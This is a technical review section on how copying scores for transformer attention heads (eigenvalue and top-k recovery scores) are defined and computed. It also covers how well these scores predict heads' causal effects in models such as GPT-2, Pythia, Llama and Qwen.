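The smallest model, in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, has a vocabulary of six names and two markers. Each input is a sequence such as "John Mary John" between the markers, and the model has to output the name that appears only once.

A version with a single head fails, although the head copies well. Attending to a name raises that name's logit a lot and lowers the others slightly. But the head attends about equally to both names, so the model gives each a probability of about 50%.

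The model with two heads is always right. The first head's $M$ amplifies without rotating or reversing, so its eigenvalue score should be close to 1. Since this head attends to both names in the opening pair, it raises both names' logits. Half of the second head's eigenvalues are positive, and half have negative real parts. The paper's interpretation is that attending to a name partly copies it and partly lowers the other name's logit.

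A short calculation suggests a simpler account. The second head attends to the correct name and to the second mention of the repeated name. Let the attention weights be $a$ and $b$, and suppose they are about the same for every pair of names. Averaged over all pairs, the head then changes the gap between the correct and the wrong logit by

$$(a - b)\,D ,$$

where $D$ is the average self-logit of a name minus the average effect of attending to one name on the logit of another. If the head attends more to the correct name, it has to copy names ($D > 0$) to be of any use. If it attends more to the repeated name, it has to suppress them ($D < 0$).

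The second case looks more likely. When every name has the same averaged embedding, the head attends mainly to the second mention of the repeated name. If it also attends this way with ordinary names, it works by suppressing the name it attends to, and is closer to a negative head than a mixed one. The entries of $M$ for the six names would settle this, but the eigenvalues don't because they also depend on the two markers.

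One person's exploratory post from 2026 gives another example of a score that hides differences between tokens. In the post's character-level model, trained on Nietzsche's writings, the top head scores 0.615 and the next highest scores 0.35. The top head raises the logit of "(" when it attends to "(", but lowers the logit of ")" when it attends to ")".

### Top-k recovery in other models

Work on larger models has often used the idea of name mover heads without the recovery score. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, found name movers in GPT-2 medium, including heads 15.14 and 16.15. Their evidence comes from path patching and from plots showing that the more a head attends to a name, the more strongly its output points towards that name. The same heads also copy colour words in a task that asks for the colour of an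 object.

GPT-2 medium also has an important negative head, 19.1, which helps the model by attending to the repeated name and lowering that name's logit. The negative heads in GPT-2 small hurt the model because they lower the logit of the correct name. A sign-reversed recovery test could not distinguish the helpful head from the harmful ones.

Tigges and colleagues used the top-five score as a pass-or-fail test for heads in the Pythia models, so their work mainly establishes when a head qualifies as a name mover.

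Other studies use variants that don't measure copying in the same way:

- Lan and colleagues pass the last token of a sequence such as "1, 2, 3" through a head and count how many members of the sequence appear among the five highest logits. A head that promoted small numbers in general could do well on this without copying any particular one.
- *Improving Transformers with Dynamically Composable Multi-Head Attention* (2024) lists the ten highest tokens for selected inputs to three heads in layer 16 of a model. One head tends to return the input token, and another turns an object into the category it belongs to. The comparison is qualitative and gives no success rate.
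- Feucht and colleagues report "token-copying scores" for Llama-3-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B. Despite the name, these measure how much a head contributes when the model repeats random tokens, so nobody should compare them with a recovery score.

There appear to be no published top-k recovery scores for models released in 2025 or 2026. Many recent models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one value matrix. Each head still has its own output matrix, and therefore its own $M$, so both scores remain easy to define. But because heads in the same group share a value matrix, their scores are not independent, which matters when counting how many heads in a model copy.

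No study seems to report figures for both scores on the same heads. Elhage and colleagues come closest, but they give numbers only for the eigenvalues and say only that the top-k count agreed. For GPT-2 small, TransformerLens plots eigenvalue scores for all 144 heads, and Wang and colleagues separately give recovery scores for the name movers and negative heads and an average for the rest.

Testing 1,000 tokens on every head of GPT-2 small takes about 5.6 trillion multiplications, which a modern graphics processor can do in seconds. Computing the eigenvalues takes about as long, so computing time doesn't explain the gap. A useful comparison would run the recovery test on random tokens as well as names, so that both scores cover the whole vocabulary.

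## How the input vector, normalisation and token list change a score

The eigenvalue score from Elhage and colleagues uses the raw embedding of each token as the head's input, while the recovery score from Wang and colleagues uses the residual stream after the first MLP layer. The scores also differ in how they handle normalisation and which tokens they cover. A head in GPT-2 small that copies cleanly could therefore get a low eigenvalue score and a high recovery score for reasons unrelated to copying.

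### The raw embedding in GPT-2

GPT-2 small uses one matrix for embedding and unembedding. A model with no layers would only embed a token and unembed it, so its logits would be $W_U W_E$, and it would do best by learning which tokens follow which. For example, "Obama" follows "Barack" much more often than the reverse. With a shared matrix, $W_U W_E$ is $W_E^{\top} W_E$, which is symmetric, so both orders must get the same logit. Each diagonal entry is the squared length of a token's embedding, so every token also raises its own logit, although words rarely repeat immediately.

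Later layers can correct this, but the shared matrix still has to serve two purposes, and training seems to favour the output. In *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of OLMo-1B, one with a shared matrix and one with separate matrices. After fitting the best linear map between matrices, they found that a token's shared vector had an average cosine similarity of 0.72 with its output vector in the other version, but only 0.53 with its input vector. A comparison of GPT-Neo with Pythia gave a similar result, with 0.64 for the output vector and 0.51 for the input vector. The two OLMo-1B versions had somewhat different training data, and the study didn't include GPT-2.

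*Copy Suppression* tests whether GPT-2 small's later layers need the raw embedding by subtracting each token's $W_E$ vector from the stream after the first MLP layer has read it. On the first 1,024 positions of 3,000 web documents, the average loss, a measure of prediction error, fell from 3.047 to 3.044, so the model did very slightly better without the raw embedding. The first MLP layer itself matters a great deal. Wang and colleagues found that the model still did well on the name task when they removed any single MLP layer except the first.

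The deletion test doesn't rule out later heads reading the raw embedding. An embedding left in the stream also raises the current token's own logit, which is usually unhelpful. Deleting it could therefore improve predictions while also damaging some heads, and the two effects could nearly cancel.

Larger models still commonly use separate embedding and unembedding matrices. Lopardo and colleagues note that Qwen3 models share one matrix up to 4 billion parameters and use separate ones from 8 billion upwards. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3 among the smaller models that share one. Separate matrices create a different problem for copying scores. In the OLMo-1B version with separate matrices, a token's input and output vectors were nearly at right angles, with an average cosine similarity of 0.01. A head that passed on raw embeddings unchanged would barely raise the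 tokens' logits, even though its $W_{OV}$ score could be 1.

### Effective embeddings and context-free states

The effective embedding of a token is the output of the first MLP layer when that layer receives only the token's own embedding. *Copy Suppression* writes it as $\mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E)$, counting layers from zero. Other studies use similar but not identical inputs:

| Input to the head | What it includes | What it leaves out | Example |
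|---|---|---|---|
| Raw embedding | the token's column of $W_E$ | everything the layers add | Elhage and colleagues |
| Effective embedding | the first MLP layer's output for the token alone | the raw embedding, position, context, later layers | *Copy Suppression* |
| Embedding plus MLP output | both of the above | position, context, later layers | *Improving Transformers with Dynamically Composable Multi-Head Attention* |
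| Stream after the first MLP layer | the above, position and some context | later layers | Wang and colleagues |
| Context-free residual state | what all layers before the head compute from the token alone | information from other words | *Copy Suppression* |

The context-free residual state is the residual stream just before the head when the model runs with every attention weight set to zero, except those on the current token and the beginning-of-sequence token. Keeping the beginning-of-sequence token matters because many heads attend to the first position when their usual function doesn't apply. In the TransformerLens guide's example with "Claire" and "Mary", the correct name's logit is higher than the other name's by 6.75 with this token and by 2.78 without it.

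*Copy Suppression* compares the two inputs on negative head 10.7, using text where the head was most useful. Keeping only the part of the head's key input that lay along the attended token's effective embedding changed attention by a median of −0.09, where the average attention had been 0.21. Keeping only the part along the context-free state changed it by a median of −0.06, so the context-free state preserves attention better, though still incompletely. This is only indirect evidence about which input suits a copying score, because the test concerns where the head attends, and a head reads keys and values through different matrices.

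The best input may also depend on the model. Elhelo and Geva applied the first MLP layer in five of their six models, including Pythia models with separate embedding matrices, but got better results without it in Llama-3.1 70B. For heads in the first attention layer, they used the raw embedding because those heads act before any MLP layer.

### An eigenvalue score from effective embeddings

The first MLP layer is nonlinear, but this is no obstacle to computing eigenvalues. Its output for each token on its own is a fixed vector. For GPT-2 small, the calculation goes as follows:

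1. Pass each of the 50,257 token embeddings through the first MLP layer, including the normalisation before it.
2. Put the results side by side as the columns of a matrix $\hat{E}$, with 768 rows and 50,257 columns.
3. Replace $W_E$ with $\hat{E}$, which gives $\hat{M} = W_U W_{OV} \hat{E}$.
4. Compute the eigenvalues of the 64 × 64 matrix $W_V\,(\hat{E}\,W_U)\,W_O$, which are the non-zero eigenvalues of $\hat{M}$.

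The first MLP layer processes each position separately before later heads average the stream across positions. A mixture of attended tokens therefore corresponds to a mixture of columns of $\hat{E}$, and $\hat{M}$ is linear at the step where heads mix tokens. The first step takes about 240 billion multiplications, but $\hat{E}\,W_U$ is the same for every head, so the extra work is done only once. A score based on context-free states uses the same formula with a different $\hat{E}$ for each layer.

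The change of input can reverse a score. Suppose the stream has two directions, and the shared matrix represents "Mary" as (1, 0) and "John" as (0, 1). The first MLP layer writes "Mary" as (0, 1) and "John" as (1, 0), and later heads read only its output. A head that copies names has to swap the directions back:

$$W_{OV} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

With effective embeddings, $\hat{M}$ is the identity matrix, so this perfect copying head has an eigenvalue score of 1 and top-1 recovery of 100%. With raw embeddings, $M$ equals $W_{OV}$, whose eigenvalues are 1 and −1. The same head then has top-1 recovery of 0% and an eigenvalue score of 0, or −1 after centring, which would suggest a perfect suppressor.

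Real first layers are unlikely to behave this neatly. But $\hat{E}\,W_U$ can reverse directions of the residual stream, which $W_E W_U$ can't do when the embedding and unembedding share a matrix, apart from the effect of the folded normalisation. Scores based on $W_{OV}$, $M$ and $\hat{M}$ can therefore all differ.

### Folding layer normalisation

Layer normalisation turns a stream vector $x$ into

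$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \bar{x}}{\sigma(x)} + \beta ,$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean of the vector's entries, $\sigma(x)$ is their standard deviation, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned. Subtracting the mean is multiplication by a fixed matrix $P$, and scaling by $\gamma$ is multiplication by a diagonal matrix $\Gamma$. A head's value vector, before its own bias, is then

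$$W_V\,\mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma(x)}\,(W_V \Gamma P)\,x + W_V \beta .$$

Folding the normalisation into the weights replaces $W_V$ with $W_V \Gamma P$ and moves $W_V\beta$ into the bias. The final normalisation is folded into $W_U$ in the same way. A score computed from unfolded weights leaves $\Gamma$ and $P$ out of both $W_V$ and $W_U$, so it is the score of a matrix the model doesn't use. TransformerLens folds the weights by default when it loads a model, but someone working from the original weights has to fold them manually.

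The division by $\sigma(x)$ depends on the text, so it cannot be folded into the weights. At the head's input, it rescales the columns of $M$ unequally, which can change the eigenvalue score but not the rankings. Elhage and colleagues note that for first-layer heads, researchers can normalise every embedding once and then ignore the step. For a later head, the correct divisor depends on the whole residual stream at that position, so normalising the effective embedding by itself is an approximation.

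At the output, normalisation divides every component and every logit at a given position by the same number. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) uses this to split the gap between two answers exactly into contributions from individual heads and MLP layers. Its model uses a simpler normalisation that divides by the root mean square, and the learned scaling again folds into the unembedding. The contributions are comparable within a prompt but may not be across prompts, because the divisor can differ.

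### Biases that favour common tokens

Folding the final normalisation also produces an unembedding bias, $W_U\beta$, which adds a fixed number to each token's logit whatever the text. In GPT-2 small, more common tokens generally have a higher bias. The TransformerLens guide lists values from 7.03 for the comma down to −3.84 for some very rare tokens. The bias is 2.90 for " John" and 1.60 for " Mary", a difference of 1.30 logits, which makes " John" 3.7 times as likely as " Mary", other things being equal.

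That is over a third of the average gap on the name task, so a single sentence can be misleading. In the guide's example, " John" leads by 4.28 logits when it is the right answer, and " Mary" leads by 2.74 when the roles are reversed. Averaging the two leads gives 3.51 logits for the task, with a preference of 0.77 for " John" whichever answer is right. The bias probably explains some of that preference, but word order may also contribute, since " John" comes first in both sentences. Wang and colleagues chose the names for both roles at random, so such preferences should mostly cancel in their averages.

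The bias doesn't depend on what a head attends to, and $M$ excludes it. A recovery test that applies the final normalisation in full includes it, so " the" starts 4.1 logits ahead of " John" and 5.4 ahead of " Mary". Reversing the sign of a head's OV matrix doesn't reverse the bias, so names are at the same disadvantage in the test for negative heads. Leaving the bias out gives a cleaner measure of the head.

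Heads also have value biases. Because attention weights sum to 1, a head adds its value bias, passed through $W_O$, in full regardless of where it attends. Elhelo and Geva omit this bias from their matrices and acknowledge that it may affect their estimates. Including it would add the same column of logits, $c$, to every column of $M$, giving $M + c\mathbf{1}^{\top}$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones.

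After centring, this addition has no effect on the eigenvalue score. Every output of a centred matrix has entries that sum to zero, so any eigenvector $v$ with a non-zero eigenvalue satisfies $\mathbf{1}^{\top}v = 0$, and the added term vanishes. The same argument applies to any component that all the input vectors share. The added column can still change the order of the logits, so it can change the recovery score.

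### Words of more than one token

Neither score applies directly to a name that the tokeniser splits. For example, "Claire" at the start of a text is two tokens in GPT-2, "Cl" and "aire". $M$ has a column for each piece but none for the whole name. Early layers can combine the pieces at the position of "aire". However, the effective embedding and the context-free state both exclude information from "Cl", so neither can represent the whole name.

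Splitting a name into tokens also affects which output the test should look for. If "Claire" is split into "Cl" and "aire", the model has to produce "Cl" first to repeat the name. A test that attends to "aire" and looks for "aire" in the output would therefore fail a head that correctly raises "Cl".

Elhelo and Geva tested whether their single-token scores also describe how heads handle multi-token words. For name copying in GPT-2 xl, the correlation between the scores and what heads promoted was 0.97 for single-token names and 0.93 for multi-token names, with each head attending only to the name's last position. In Pythia 12B, the correlations were 0.87 and 0.76. Heads that do well on single-token names therefore tend to do well on multi-token names, but a single-token score doesn't give the success rate on multi-token names.

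### The token list and k

Elhelo and Geva ran the recovery test on two lists, one of common words and one of names. They counted a head as copying if it recovered at least 15% of a list:

| Model | k | Heads passing on words | Heads passing on names | Best head on words | Best head on names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 xl | 1 | 35 | 71 | 52% | 92% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 1 | 11 | 27 | 53% | 96% |
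| Pythia 12B | 1 | 9 | 23 | 42% | 65% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 3 | 2 | 3 | 18% | 71% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 3 | 1 | 14 | 22% | 83% |

In Llama-3.1 70B, the test identifies 14 copying heads with one token list and only one with the other. This may be because some heads specialise in names. Common words may also fail more often because they have more close variants in the vocabulary. Llama-3.1 has about a dozen tokens for "please", including German translations, compared with five in GPT-2. If a head reads one of these tokens and ranks three others above it, the test counts a failure at $k = 3$.

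Elhelo and Geva raised $k$ for the Llama models for this reason. Their vocabulary is about two and a half times as large, so with the larger $k$ the chance rate stays at roughly 0.002%. But equal chance rates don't guarantee that the scores allow equally for token variants. The choice of $k$ can matter a lot, as head 10.7 shows. In 42% of the cases that *Copy Suppression* examined, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed but not the most suppressed.

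The word list contains less than 1% of the tokens an eigenvalue score covers, and it excludes word fragments and odd strings. It began with 500 words drawn from the 10,000 most frequent, of which 436 were single tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary. The name lists also differ between models, with 132 names for GPT-2, 113 for Pythia and 134 for Llama-3.1, because each tokeniser splits different names.

An eigenvalue score can use the same token list as a recovery test if we keep only the listed tokens' columns of $\hat{E}$ and the matching rows of $W_U$, centre those rows, and repeat the 64 × 64 calculation. For a list of names, the score then measures whether the head promotes an input name relative to the other names. A head that raises all names equally would have no non-zero eigenvalues, so its score would be undefined instead of 1.

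For a baseline, Elhelo and Geva replaced each head's OV matrix with random numbers of matching mean and spread. Across all the relations they tested, 5 of 1,200 random matrices passed the 15% threshold in GPT-2 xl, compared with 250 trained heads. No random matrices passed in the other models. This rules out similarity between embeddings as the main explanation for the passes, but a head could still pass by promoting names in general. A second baseline would detect this by counting how often a different name, chosen at random from the list, reaches the top $k$ when the head attends to "Mary". If that rate is close to the recovery score, the head isn't copying individual names.

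### What to report with a copying score

- Statistic: the exact formula, since "fraction of positive eigenvalues" can mean several things, and whether it applies to $W_{OV}$ or the full OV matrix.
- Input vector: raw embedding, effective embedding, context-free state or stream from real text, and whether the text began with a start marker.
- Normalisation: whether the weights are folded, how the inputs are scaled, and which biases the calculation includes.
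- Centring: whether each column has its mean subtracted, and over which tokens.
- Token list: its source and size, and what happened to words of more than one token.
- $k$: the value used, along with the result at $k = 1$.
- Baseline: scores for random matrices and for the model's other heads, preferably as a full distribution, and the rate for mismatched tokens.

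## Do high-scoring heads copy on real text and under intervention?

Both scores describe a head that puts all its attention on one token. On real text, a head spreads its attention over many positions, reads a residual stream that already contains context, and writes a vector that later layers may amplify or cancel. A head can therefore score close to the maximum and barely affect the model's predictions.

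Testing whether high-scoring heads copy on real text requires running the model. Some researchers only observe the heads, as Wang and colleagues did when they correlated the name movers' attention with the names' logits. Others change something inside the model and check whether the output changes accordingly.

### Copying on random tokens

Olsson and colleagues test heads for copying on a sequence of random tokens that then repeats. They use copying in the simple sense that a head raises the logit of the token it attends to. An induction head must also match prefixes, which means it attends to tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token. Random tokens suit this test because the model can't use what it learned about which words go together to predict them.

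Liu (2026), in *The Readout Shortcut*, measures the two properties on sequences of 50 random tokens, each repeated once. The prefix-matching score is a head's average attention from each token in the second half to the token that followed its first occurrence. The copying score is the head's direct contribution to the logit of the correct next token. This score is slightly stricter than the definition it follows, because a head that attended to the wrong token and copied it perfectly would meet Olsson and colleagues' definition of copying but gain nothing on Liu's score.

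Olsson and colleagues turned to a behavioural definition because eigenvalues are much harder to interpret in large models with MLP layers. They connected this definition to the weights only in small models, where they could explain the heads' mechanism. Agreement between the two is least surprising in small models without MLP layers, because $M$ leaves out very little there. This agreement doesn't show that a high eigenvalue score predicts copying in a model like GPT-2 small, where most of the parameters are in layers that $M$ ignores.

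### Head 10.7, from the weights to web text

The most thorough check of a weight-based reading is of head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, one of the two negative heads from the name task. *Copy Suppression* describes the head's main role in three steps: earlier components predict a token that already appears in the text, head 10.7 attends to that earlier appearance, and it lowers the token's logit. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers favour "love", and head 10.7 suppresses it, which leaves more probability for "war".

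The weight test is in effect a sign-reversed recovery test with $k = 10$, run on the whole vocabulary with effective embeddings as input. For 84.70% of tokens, the self-logit is among the ten lowest entries in its column, compared with 0.02% by chance. Many of the other tokens come close, since the self-logit is in the lowest 5% of the column for 98.86% of all tokens, leaving fewer than 600 outside.

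The researchers then ran the model on OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training data, and collected cases in which the head attended strongly to an earlier token. In 78.24% of these cases, that token was among the ten tokens that the head's direct effect suppressed most.

The first percentage weights every token in the vocabulary equally, while the second counts a token each time the head attends to it. The second could have been far lower if the failures had been concentrated among the tokens the head attends to most. The inputs also differ, because the residual stream on real text carries context that the effective embedding lacks. A drop of only 6.5 points is therefore good evidence that the result from the weights also holds on real text, at least for this head.

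The top-ten criterion is fairly lenient, though. *Copy Suppression* found the attended token in the top ten but not first in 42% of cases. If those cases come from the same sample, the head suppressed that token more than any other in only about 36% of cases.

Neither percentage shows how much of the head's influence comes from suppressing attended tokens. To measure that, the researchers removed everything else the head does and checked how far the model's predictions moved. They applied two restrictions:

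1. From each vector the head writes, keep only the part along the attended token's unembedding vector, and only if it lowers that token's logit.
2. Keep only what the head writes from the 5% of source tokens that the model already predicts most strongly at that point, and replace the rest with averages.

KL divergence, which is zero for identical probabilities and grows as they move apart, measured the difference between the resulting predictions and the original ones. The baseline replaced the head's whole direct effect with its average. The first restriction preserved 81.1% of the head's effect, the second 95.2%, and both together 76.9%. In the 1% of cases where the head mattered most, both together preserved 88.1%.

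Only the first restriction bears on copying scores, because it limits the head to suppressing whatever it attends to. The 81.1% figure overstates how closely the restricted head matches the original. For small changes, KL divergence grows with roughly the square of the change in logits, so a remaining divergence of 18.9% means an error about 43% as large as the head's full effect. Head 10.7 mostly suppresses the attended token, but it also writes other things that affect predictions.

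$M$ suits this head well because most of the head's effect on the model's loss comes through the direct path to the logits, the only path $M$ includes. A head that acts mainly through later components could have equally clear weights but a much less predictable effect.

In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) scaled the attention of the same head and of negative head 11.10. Their prompts state a falsehood and then repeat the sentence without its ending, as in "The official language of Australia is Indonesian. The official language of Australia is". When they multiplied the heads' attention to the false word, GPT-2 gave the correct answer more often. The share of correct answers peaked at a factor of ten. At higher factors, the model increasingly produced neither the correct answer nor the false one.

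Earlier work had not settled whether such heads suppress statements that conflict with what the model has learned or suppress repetition in general. Campregher and colleagues found that strengthening them also suppresses the correct answer when the prompt contains it, which supports the second explanation. The weights support it too, since a head that suppresses nearly every token in the vocabulary is unlikely to target false statements in particular. However, the size of the effect after multiplying an attention weight by ten doesn't describe the head's normal behaviour, because the result can exceed 1, the maximum a softmax allows.

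### Changing the token a head reads

Head 10.7 passed a test of how much it suppresses the attended token. A more direct test of copying is to change what a head reads and check whether its output changes to match. Dahiya and Blondin (2026) did this in *Copying Before Suppression*, while studying an odd stage in the training of the Pythia models. The models' accuracy at choosing between the two names in the name task starts near 50%, falls well below it, and then recovers. In Pythia-160M, it falls to 31.7% after 2,000 of 143,000 training steps, even though the model's general predictions improve throughout. At this stage the model prefers "John", which the sentence repeats, to "Mary".

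Dahiya and Blondin suspected that some heads copy the repeated name, and selected candidates by intervention rather than by a copying score. A head qualified if replacing its output made the right name more probable and increased that name's lead over both the repeated name and an unrelated third name. In Pythia-160M, 21 of the 144 heads qualified. Replacing all 21 outputs with averages from prompts without a repeated name raised the right name's logit by 0.80 relative to the repeated name's, on names and sentence templates not used in the selection.

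That experiment shows that the heads do harm, but they might do it without copying. To find out, Dahiya and Blondin replaced only the heads' value vectors at the first "John" with those from a prompt that had a different name there. The second "John" and the rest of the prompt stayed the same.

For a single head, the expected result follows from the columns of $M$, computed from the stream as it really is. Swapping the value of token $t$ for that of token $t'$, at a position with attention weight $A$, changes the two tokens' logits directly by

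$$\Delta_t = A\,(M_{tt'} - M_{tt}), \qquad \Delta_{t'} = A\,(M_{t't'} - M_{t't}).$$

When one name is replaced with another, a head that copies both names lowers the logit of the original name and raises that of the replacement. In the invented matrix for "Mary", "John" and "store", replacing "John" with "Mary" at an attention weight of 0.5 changes the logit of "John" by $0.5 \times (1 - 3) = -1$ and that of "Mary" by $0.5 \times (4 - 1) = +1.5$. If a head raised the logits of all names equally, the replacement would change neither logit, so this test excludes heads that promote names in general, even though they can pass a recovery test.

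In every model, the heads' output followed the new name:

| Model at its lowest accuracy | Heads changed | Logit of the original name | Logit of the new name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 21 | −2.03 | +2.26 |
| Pythia-160M, separate training run | 12 | −0.48 | +0.55 |
| Pythia-410M | 17 | −0.73 | +0.75 |
| Pythia-1B | 22 | −0.36 | +0.42 |

This is strong evidence that each set of heads carries the identity of the name it reads. It doesn't show that every head in a set does, because the swap changed all of them at once.

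### A score of 0.674 and a warning about it

Dahiya and Blondin also did a descriptive analysis of the five heads in Pythia-160M that pushed hardest towards the repeated name. They checked whether each head attends to that name from the end of the sentence and whether its OV matrix maps the name towards that name's output direction. Four of the five passed. Head 5.9, which the paper writes as L5H9, had a copying output score of 0.674. The paper gives no formula for this score, so it can't be compared with an eigenvalue score or a recovery rate.

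All five heads are among the 21 that the intervention had selected. Five heads drawn at random would all be in that set about once in 24,000 draws. But the two selections aren't independent, since a head that pushes hard towards the wrong name is likely to do harm. The overlap supports using a head's direct contribution to the logits to judge its importance more than it supports using the copying score, which Dahiya and Blondin calculated only after choosing the five.

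They caution against relying on such a score, arguing that a head's output can decode as copying even if the decoded direction doesn't cause the behaviour. Their evidence comes from a related experiment on the residual stream, where they found a direction at the second "John" that distinguishes repeated names from new ones. Removing this direction should have improved accuracy if it caused the model's mistake, but accuracy fell from 31.7% to 23.0% as they removed more of it. Removing random directions changed little.

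The caution is sound, but the experiment supports it only by analogy, because it concerns a direction that encodes repetition, at one position in the stream, and not the output of head 5.9 or any other head. A more direct test would remove the part of head 5.9's output along the attended name's unembedding vector and measure whether the preference for "John" weakens. *Copy Suppression* did nearly the reverse with head 10.7, keeping that part and removing the rest.

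Another of Dahiya and Blondin's controls bears more directly on whether descriptive measures can identify the heads that matter. For each selected head, they looked for heads in the same layer with similar attention to the names, output size, push towards the repeated name, and specificity of the name encoding in the value vector. They built 200 sets of these look-alikes. In Pythia-160M, replacing the selected heads improved the gap by 1.09 logits, while replacing a look-alike set never improved it by more than 0.06. In the separate training run, the selected heads improved it by 0.319 and the best look-alike set by 0.316, so the difference almost vanished.

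The first result seems to show that heads with the same measurable properties can differ greatly in importance, but the matched heads may not have been very similar. Each layer of Pythia-160M has only 12 heads, and the selection had already taken four from layer 4 and four from layer 9, leaving eight in each.

### What a copying head writes

Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, chose heads in five models, from GPT-2 XL to Llama-3.1-8B, using a score much closer to the ones in this reference. They studied why an irrelevant sentence can damage an answer. For instance, adding "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is" lowers the logit of "Berlin". For each head, they measured how far the vector it writes for a token points towards that token's unembedding vector, and subtracted the average for the other tokens in the text. This is like a centred self-logit,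 except that the average is over nearby tokens instead of the vocabulary. They kept the ten highest-scoring heads in each model.

These heads also passed a source-swap test. When the researchers replaced one token's value and held attention fixed, the heads' output moved towards the new token and away from the old one, more than in control heads. The selected heads were likely to pass because the selection already favoured heads that write in the direction of the source token. The effect at the end of the prompt was only on the order of thousandths, partly because a head rarely gives much attention to any one word of an irrelevant sentence.

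In a pattern such as "A B … A", the earlier "A" cues copying heads to attend to "B" and copy it. In a further experiment, Kukreja and colleagues replaced that earlier "A" with another token and left "B" where it was. The heads' contribution to "B" fell to between 7% and 26% of its previous value. Most of the loss probably came from changes in attention, because the OV matrices were the same in both cases. The heads' copying scores would therefore be the same with and without the cue.

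The vectors these heads write only weakly resemble the unembedding vectors of the tokens they copy. Kukreja and colleagues compared each head's output with an attention-weighted mixture of the source tokens' unembedding vectors and found cosine similarities between 0.03 and 0.25. At 0.25, only about 6% of the output's squared length lies in the mixture's direction.

Cosine similarities between 0.03 and 0.25 are compatible with substantial copying, because the low rank of the OV matrix limits how similar the vectors can be. A head in Llama-3.1-8B writes into a 128-dimensional subspace of the 4,096-dimensional stream. For a typical random direction in the stream, the best-matching vector in that subspace has a cosine similarity of only about $\sqrt{128/4096}$, or 0.18. The attended token only has to gain more than other tokens do, and a small component in the right direction can be enough.

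Some of the rest of the heads' output is also meaningful. In all five models, the copying heads favoured words associated with the source token more than a pure copy of the token would. A head that attends to "Computers" may therefore promote related words as well as "Computers". This would register only as noise in either copying score, unless the related words pushed the attended token out of the top $k$.

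### Retrieving an answer without repeating a token

In long documents, models often have to produce an answer that doesn't appear at the position they attend to. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, give the example of a head that attends to "Eiffel Tower" and promotes "Yuki", the name of a person the text connects with the tower. A test that requires the attended token and the produced token to match would miss this head.

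Their alternative asks how much a head writes towards the correct answer, whatever it reads. For an answer token $y$ and a source position $j$, the contribution is

$$\phi_j = A_j \; u_y \cdot W_O v_j ,$$

where $A_j$ is the attention weight, $v_j$ is the value vector and $u_y$ is the answer's unembedding vector. They add up $\phi_j$ over the passage that contains the relevant fact and subtract what a passage of equal length elsewhere in the text would contribute on average. Unlike a weight score, this one includes attention and needs the right answer.

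To test the selected heads, Gema and colleagues replaced each head's query vector with an average, so the head could no longer adjust its attention to the question. They scored the model's answers from 0 to 1 by word overlap with the correct ones. Disabling the 50 highest-scoring heads in Qwen3-8B this way lowered the answer score from 0.401 to 0.000. Disabling 50 heads chosen by the standard token-matching test lowered it to 0.292, and disabling random heads changed it very little. The model's recall of facts from training and its simple arithmetic stayed near their usual levels.

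Gema and colleagues checked whether disabling any heads that strongly promote the answer would make it less likely. They disabled heads that contribute strongly to the answer's logit, but mainly from other parts of the text. This did about as little damage as disabling random heads.

The heads are not fully distinct from copying heads, since disabling them also damaged literal retrieval in five of six models, though less than it damaged non-literal retrieval. The ranking is better at identifying a group of heads than at ordering the heads within it. A ranking based on a direct causal test shared only two of its top ten heads with this one in Qwen3-8B, and three in Gemma-3-12B.

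These heads could have high copying scores, but the paper doesn't report them. If earlier layers have already written "Yuki" into the residual stream at "Tower", a head can produce "Yuki" by passing on what it reads there. The same OV matrix might also copy "Yuki" when the head attends to the name itself. Such a head fails the token-matching test because the attended token is "Tower", even though the head only passes information on. Computing the eigenvalue score for each of the 50 heads would help separate heads that pass on stored information from heads that transform what they read.

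### Do copying scores predict which heads matter?

Liu studied this question in arithmetic. Small models often write out a calculation before answering, and Liu found that three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters mostly repeat the last number in that calculation as their answer. When Liu put a wrong number there, in a phrase such as "the answer is", Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B repeated it 87% to 95% of the time, even though the preceding steps were correct. Gemma-2-2B was more selective. Repeating a number from earlier in the text seems like an ideal task for copying heads.

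Liu compared the 20 heads with the highest induction scores, meaning the product of the prefix-matching and copying scores, with the 20 heads that seemed most involved in copying the answer:

| Model | Heads in model | Shared heads in the two top-20 lists | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 208 | 7 | 1.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 | 5 | 0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 336 | 2 | 1.2 |

The overlap is well above chance in Gemma and Llama but not in Qwen. Qwen is the only model for which the second list clearly comes from a causal test. In that test, Liu took each head's output from a run with the steps in order, inserted it into a run with the steps shuffled, and measured how far the correct answer's logit recovered. The rank correlation between the induction score and this causal ranking was 0.05. When Qwen's heads were ranked by how much they attend to the answer instead, the correlation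 was 0.25, almost the same as the 0.25 Liu reports for Llama. If the Llama and Gemma lists also rest on attention, their better overlap may show only that heads which attend well on random tokens also attend well on arithmetic.

This is also not a clean test of copying scores. The induction score multiplies attention by a contribution that also depends on attention, so the OV matrix has relatively little influence on the ranking. A head with no tendency to match prefixes would rank near the bottom even if its OV matrix were ideal. Nobody appears to have compared the eigenvalue score or the recovery score alone with a causal ranking of all the heads in a model.

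Disabling heads had different effects in Llama and Qwen. Disabling the five Llama heads that attended most to the answer cut accuracy from 99% to 79%, while disabling random sets of five had no effect. None of the 21 new errors repeated the number in the text, and 14 were two or three times the correct answer, as if the model had started calculating again. In Qwen, disabling the top five heads changed nothing, and Liu had to disable 17 to roughly halve accuracy. A head can therefore copy the answer without being necessary, because other heads copy it too.

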